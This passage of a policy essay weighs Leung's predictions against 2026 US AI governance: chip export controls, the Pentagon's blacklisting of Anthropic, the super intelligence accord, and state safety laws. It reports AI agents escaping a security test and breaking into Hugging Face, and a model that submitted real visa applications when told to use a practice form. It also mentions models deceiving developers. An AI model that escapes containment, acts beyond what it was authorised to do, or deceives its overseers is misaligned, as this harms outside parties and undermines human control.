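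NIST began the third contest in 2016 to find encryption methods that would resist quantum computers, which could in theory break the public-key methods of the 1970s. It accepted 69 proposals. In 2022 two academics in Belgium broke one of the later candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE had survived years of expert scrutiny, and a closed process might well have missed the flaw. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and wants users to abandon the old methods by 2035. But some suspicion remains. In 2022 Bernstein, who had helped to design several of the entries, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA.

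The government's advice to the public has also changed. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records, listened to some conversations and reportedly reached systems that the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. That December the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, and one of its leaders recommended encryption to everyone. The FBI more cautiously recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for products whose makers can still hand over readable messages when a court orders them to.

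## Have export controls and military contracts given the government a hold on AI firms?

The government allowed most commercial encryption to be exported in 2000, but Leung expected it to try export controls again with AI. Her thesis ended with three predictions about AI, and events since 2019 have tested two of them.

She predicted that the state would use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms and researchers, mainly to keep technology, knowledge and skilled people from American adversaries. She thought the controls would have limited effect, particularly on software, because encryption had spread despite export controls. She also expected AI firms and the international research community to resist. She predicted that AI firms would split over whether to sell to the military. A few famous firms might refuse on ethical grounds, but less visible ones would take the work.

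Leung called these predictions conservative by design, because they extend past patterns and don't account for exceptional events. She accepted that AI might be an exception, either because firms might have become more powerful than their predecessors or because rivalry with China might help the government organise them more successfully than she predicted.

### The controls land on chips

In 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to control AI as an "emerging technology". In January 2020 it restricted one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images. More important controls, on chips, followed in October 2022. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them.

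| Date | Main change for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The most powerful AI chips, and machines for making them, need a licence; Nvidia designs slower chips for China, including the H800 |
| October 2023 | The limits catch the H800 too, and Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales |
| August 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
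| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Foreign data centres need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a more ambitious "diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Close allies could have bought them fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have stayed cut off. The rule also covered the weights of the largest models (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run), unless anyone could download them. Nvidia attacked the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the government formally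 repealed the rule only in November 2026, in a document stating that it "has never been enforced".

### Permission to sell, but few buyers

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for months that keeping American chips out of China helped Chinese chipmakers. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200, which on paper has more than six times the computing power of the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and that the government charged a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country, which avoided the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

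The Commerce Department used its new discretion generously. By May 2026 it had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, according to House committee data reported in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts total approvals at nearly 880,000 chips and says more than 30 percent were for firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That share appears to count all four companies, but only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was on the list when the department approved the sales.

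Some of the vetting looks weak. One approved buyer, New Matrix, had an address in an empty building near Beijing, according to a New York Times investigation described in Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed sources who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

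Washington could decide what Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, but it could not make China buy the chips. Few reached the mainland, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, China let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, without saying why. Its licensed sales to China had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue.

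### Renting instead of buying

The October 2023 rule barred exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but it did not mention renting them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the biggest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there openly sold computing time to Chinese customers for years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department now claims the 2023 wording always banned such sales.

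The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says it should stop companies getting round the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The same requirement applies to data centres that give this much access to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

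The supplier also has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Most shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence too.

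The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because it has more orders elsewhere than it can fill. If Nvidia is right, it has less reason to fight this rule than the earlier ones. Its political position was also weak. Huang had lost his post days before, while Congress was asking whether Nvidia had interfered in a smuggling investigation.

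### Why not control the models?

A chip is easier to control than a model because it is a physical object that few companies can make. Nvidia designs the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them. A model's weights are a file, which people can copy as easily as they copied Zimmermann's encryption program.

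Many developers also publish their weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that by early 2026 most of the leading open models for reasoning came from China, so American controls on such models would have kept little from Chinese users. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best weights private, which makes those weights easier to control, but the only serious attempt to do so, the diffusion rule, lapsed. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule requires a licence when a data centre's chips train or supply models for Chinese companies. It does not restrict the models themselves.

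This changes Leung's prediction more than it confirms it. She doubted that controls on AI software would work, and the government largely acted as if it agreed. But she rated microprocessors "low" on security relevance when she chose her cases, and did not suggest that they would become the main point of control over AI.

### Have the chip controls worked?

Chinese companies have certainly obtained restricted chips, but little is known about how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before (its middle estimate was 140,000). Even so, the US government approved the sale of about six times that middle estimate in 2026, so legal sales could have supplied far more chips than smuggling had, if Beijing had accepted them.

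The controls' effect on Chinese AI is even harder to judge. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models. They may have kept those companies from catching up, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

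Both sides of the argument cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's best in January 2025. Grogan treats R1's training cost, reportedly under $6 million, as proof that huge spending on chips was unnecessary. That figure covers only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and leaves out the earlier research. DeepSeek trained that underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence about the gap in the first rule than about the later rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

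The controls have probably also helped Chinese chipmakers, by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. American satellite controls similarly helped foreign suppliers of parts. But China was trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and the limits on chipmaking machines slow that work. The evidence suggests that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but it doesn't show how much this held back their models.

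Leung's first prediction was partly right. The government turned to export controls, and Nvidia resisted and won important concessions. But the controls burdened companies that sell chips and computing time, while American developers of AI models could carry on much as before. Some developers supported the controls, and Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, publicly called for stricter ones. Researchers had less reason to protest than the cryptographers of the 1970s, since chip controls do not stop anyone from publishing a paper. The government hardly tried to control software, so Leung's doubts about doing so remain largely untested.

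### Google leaves the Pentagon and comes back

Leung's second prediction grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it, but after employees protested, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Many people concluded that Silicon Valley firms would refuse military work.

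Leung disagreed, and listed companies that were already selling AI to the military. But several of them, including BAE Systems and Raytheon, were old defence contractors whose cooperation was never in doubt. Anduril, a young company that began working on Maven, was better evidence.

The famous firms then changed their minds. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. That summer the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

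These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). That is about 400 times the most it could have earned from its agreement. The department therefore had much less influence over the AI developers than it had over Boeing in the 1950s, as became clear when it tried to change Anthropic's terms.

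### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

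In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

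Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar limits on surveillance and the use of force.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws on 3 March. The department then gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

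### Two laws, two results

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
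|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes, and the government showed none | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The department gave no proper notice | This broke the law | A harmless error |
| Result | The wider ban is unlawful | The department can exclude Claude from its own contracts |

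The rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court accepted that the other law requires a bad motive and did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But it found that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 does not require one, though the dissenting judge thought it did. The two courts do disagree about why the government acted, which matters because the Constitution forbids punishing a company for its opinions.

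For now, Anthropic can work with civilian agencies, and contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the department. Contractors have to remove Claude from the department's work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

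### Who decides what is too dangerous?

The government's main argument is that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms kept Claude out of weapons development and battlefield management. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The department also denies wanting to do what Anthropic fears. A spokesman quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement.

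There was also some evidence that Claude might be unreliable for the government. It had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the appeals court thought a similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to supply essential software while controlling its lawful uses.

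Anthropic's case rests partly on what its product can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, though the appeals court relied on evidence that the company had said one possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

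Judge Lin found the government's conduct inconsistent. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a risk, and officials kept negotiating with the company afterwards. By the time she ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the department installed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court still thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

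The department has a good reason to avoid software that might refuse a lawful order, and nobody disputes that it can buy from someone else. The dispute is over whether it can also stop its contractors from using the product, which puts much more pressure on a supplier than losing one customer. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as seeing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic said its losses could reach billions of dollars, but it did not give in, and investors still bought its shares in November.

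Leung's second prediction was also partly right. AI firms did sell to the military whatever their employees thought, but she had expected the best-known firms to be the most likely to refuse. By the summer of 2025, four of the best-known developers had signed agreements, including Google, whose earlier withdrawal had started the argument. The later disagreement was over terms, and even Anthropic, which the government punished, was willing to let the military use Claude for almost everything except the two uses it had ruled out.

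## Who is writing the rules for advanced AI in the United States?

Leung's third prediction was that AI researchers would lose political influence. They seemed to have plenty when she wrote in 2019. Google had left Project Maven after its employees protested, and objections from its privacy staff had slowed its plans for a censored search engine in China. Leung thought these cases might be exceptions. In her historical cases, firms gained power over researchers as they paid for more of the research, and protests at other AI firms had already failed. Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government customers after its staff objected, and Microsoft kept its contract with the immigration enforcement agency.

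Leung also expected the law to constrain AI firms more as rivalry with China grew and the public became more worried. By early December 2026, laws in California and other states did constrain the biggest developers, but the federal government had mostly asked companies for promises. Leung considered only the federal government, so her prediction has no separate place for the states.

### Promises to the White House

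In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well AI models can hack into computers, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). That week officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. They kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

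On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", a term the industry usually reserves for systems that surpass humans.

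Under the terms reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text says governments might later turn its steps into law. It also describes the audits only vaguely. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in December that lawmakers still have to define what an AI audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Both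 spoke at an event described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued with Anthropic over military use. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives their backgrounds. All four have law degrees and none is a scientist.

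At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) notes that Clayton might let the industry set up its own regulatory body.

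The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that gets around the operator's limits. Such an action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

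*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of a model that Anthropic told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Under the guidance, a developer should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the cause and strengthen its controls before the system resumes work, and can also report near misses. Hoefer points out that a frank report would help anyone who later sued or prosecuted the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep reports short.

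### Who checks the promises?

The federal government has little capacity to check what companies tell it. NIST's centre for testing AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), helped write the October guidance. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a secondhand account, reports that the centre has a budget of only $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its regular assessments.

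The centre gets some of its tests from industry. Scale AI supplied the newest, a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Meta, one of the developers the government may need to test, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

The FTC has stronger legal powers. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have could face a case under existing law. That might eventually make the accord partly enforceable. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. This puts Ferguson in an awkward position, because he leads the FTC while helping to run a force that depends on these companies' cooperation.

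### Can Washington overrule the states?

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. The technology industry wants preemption because different rules in each state raise costs. The CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the savings estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Many of the 131 laws have little to do with the most advanced models.

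| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court ruled on a federal lawsuit |
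| February 2026 | White House letter against a safety bill in Utah | The bill died in the Utah Senate |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | 203 state lawmakers opposed it |
| July 2026 | FTC proposal to treat some state laws as already overridden | Still a proposal in late November |
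| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bar new state rules on developers' audits, transparency and incident reports | One of its authors is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

None of these attempts has produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has had more success with pressure. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent before the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still won 69.5 percent of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator.

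In November the Justice Department announced a task force that takes over the work of its earlier, narrower AI task force. It will advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the most serious federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which limits it to a few companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements, including independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risks.

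Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The outline would also require companies to disclose and audit "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their own successors.

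Even so, a strong law is unlikely soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin wants tougher rules and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid being blocked. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members. The Democrats have 56 and at least 259, so they would need many Republicans. At the December event, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

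### Binding rules from California and New York

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

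The reporting duty is narrow, covering incidents such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Twenty incomplete visa applications would probably not qualify, though they would under the federal guidance, which is not binding on companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Other states have regulated particular uses of AI. Illinois, for example, has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

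California may go much further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had appointed in September. The group proposed that the state, rather than each company, set basic safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and use, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state could also cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt these proposals.

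A state law of this kind affects users everywhere, because a developer trains one model for all its customers and the safety plan it writes for California in practice covers them all. This gives California much of the influence that Congress has declined to use, and explains why the industry is so keen on federal preemption of state laws.

### What do the companies want?

AI companies wrote their own rules first. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. These documents list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires one of these abilities. The company decides whether a model has done so, and it can rewrite the framework. In its 2025 version, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable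 safeguards.

SB 53 made these promises partly enforceable, because a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published plan. But the company still chooses most of what goes into the plan, a weakness Newsom's advisers want to fix.

AI firms have split over legal constraints, which Leung expected them to resist. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a less strict bill, while OpenAI preferred federal rules. On 2 June 2026, a day after Trump signed an executive order on AI security, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan in detail. By September both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were calling for government guardrails (Free Press Journal, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence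 Accord*).

Supporters of a federal law may want stricter or looser rules, however. A weak law that overrode state laws would leave companies with fewer obligations than they have now. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Its other main backer was Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Kupor used to be a managing partner. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

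### Did the July break-in bring regulation?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Leung argues that a shift such as growing public alarm can lead the government to use its legal powers over a technology it had left to companies. Officials and legislators were very active in the months after the break-in, but they had started some of that work before it.

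| Date in 2026 | What followed | Was it already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Yes, Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft in June |
| Early August | Voluntary federal framework for testing hacking abilities | Probably, since officials finalised it within weeks |
| September | Newsom's expert group, and an order to speed up two new laws on independent checks | The group was new, but both laws began as bills in 2025 |
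| 29 September | White House accord | Apparently not |
| 30 September | FTC inquiry confirmed | Yes, it began before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Apparently not |
| 16 October | Voluntary guidance on incidents | Partly, since NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May |
| 18 November | California proposals for emergency shutdowns | Apparently not |

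Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the October guidance to a White House plan of July 2025.

The effect of this one incident is hard to isolate. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed several more, often weeks or months after they happened. The November election also mattered. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but many may have been thinking about data centres near their homes.

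The incidents seem to have broadened the debate. In the spring, politicians were mainly arguing about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. By November they were also discussing how quickly companies must report a runaway agent and who can order them to switch it off. But nearly five months after the break-in, there was still no new federal law. Congress acted much faster after the anthrax letters of 2001, restricting access to dangerous germs within about six weeks. However, those letters killed five people and came just after the much larger September 11 attacks.

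### Have researchers lost influence?

Also in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Leung defines researchers as scientists in universities and non-profit institutes, so most of the signatories would not qualify. But the protests she discussed when she made the prediction were mainly by employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so it would be unfair to her critics to leave out employees now.

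The letter had few visible results. The accord's main terms do not limit the pace of development, and Trump still opposes slowing it. California's proposal to cap recursive self-improvement comes closest to the letter's subject, but it also followed months of incidents. The letter is also a poor test of employees' power because, given the endorsements, it cannot show whether employees could have forced their companies to act against their wishes. Google's employees did so in 2018, but the change they won lasted less than seven years.

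Academics have had more influence, at least in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other experts for advice, and their 2025 report helped shape SB 53. The announcement of his 2026 recommendations names four advisers, three of them professors. One of these professors, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of OpenAI proposed in 2019 that governments license private organisations to regulate AI companies. SB 813, one of the laws Newsom told agencies to speed up, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

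Outside researchers have also found problems that companies had not disclosed, including some of the agents' break-outs. Their influence differs from that of the biologists in the 1970s, who did the risky experiments themselves and could agree to stop. Few universities can afford to train a leading AI model, so academics mostly study models that companies have built. They depend on companies for access and on politicians to act on what they find.

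The third prediction therefore fits Washington much better than California. The Super Intelligence Force has asked scientists for a report but has none among its leaders, and the federal testing centre is short of money and independence. Leung also expected national security laws to restrict researchers' movements and publications. None of the AI measures described here does that, and SB 53 gives some researchers new protection by barring developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

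## Which of the three does advanced AI most resemble?

Leung classifies AI as a "civilian-first" technology, like biotechnology and unlike aerospace and cryptography. Researchers launched the field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and the government was at first interested mainly in its economic value. Military uses became central only after 2014, when the Pentagon announced a strategy for using autonomous systems to stay ahead of its rivals.

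The label leaves out who paid for the research. By Leung's own account, DARPA funded much of the early work on AI. In this respect AI is closer to public-key cryptography, which academics invented partly with the navy's money. Leung also writes that the Defense Department pushed laboratories towards military projects in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1984 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that AI should not be used in complex weapons in unpredictable conditions, and Anthropic made a similar argument about autonomous warfare in 2026.

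Origin is one of six features that help to explain how much control the government had over the older technologies.

| Test | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or military origin | Military, for rockets and satellites | Civilian, in universities | Military, then reinvented in universities | Civilian ideas, much military money |
| Government's share of sales | Large for most firms | Small, though public insurance pays for many medicines | Small | Very small |
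| Scarce physical input | Yes: factories, engines and launch sites | Mostly not | No: an ordinary computer is enough | Yes: advanced chips and the power to run them |
| Ease of copying the knowledge | Low: drawings are little use without factories and practice | Moderate: a trained biologist can follow a published method | High: a few lines of instructions | High for published methods and weights, low for what companies keep private |
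| Availability abroad | A few countries | Wide | Wide by the 1990s | Wide for open models, narrow for the best chips |
| Legal protection for publishing | Weak: technical data on the Munitions List need a licence | Strong, unless the work is classified or a funder restricts it | Partial: source code is speech, but a licence rule may still be lawful | Probably strong for papers, untested for weights |

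Advanced AI has the most in common with cryptography, which it resembles at least partly in sales, copying, foreign availability and legal protection. But counting similarities is misleading, because AI's one clear similarity to aerospace, its need for scarce equipment, made the chip controls possible.

### How much does the government buy?

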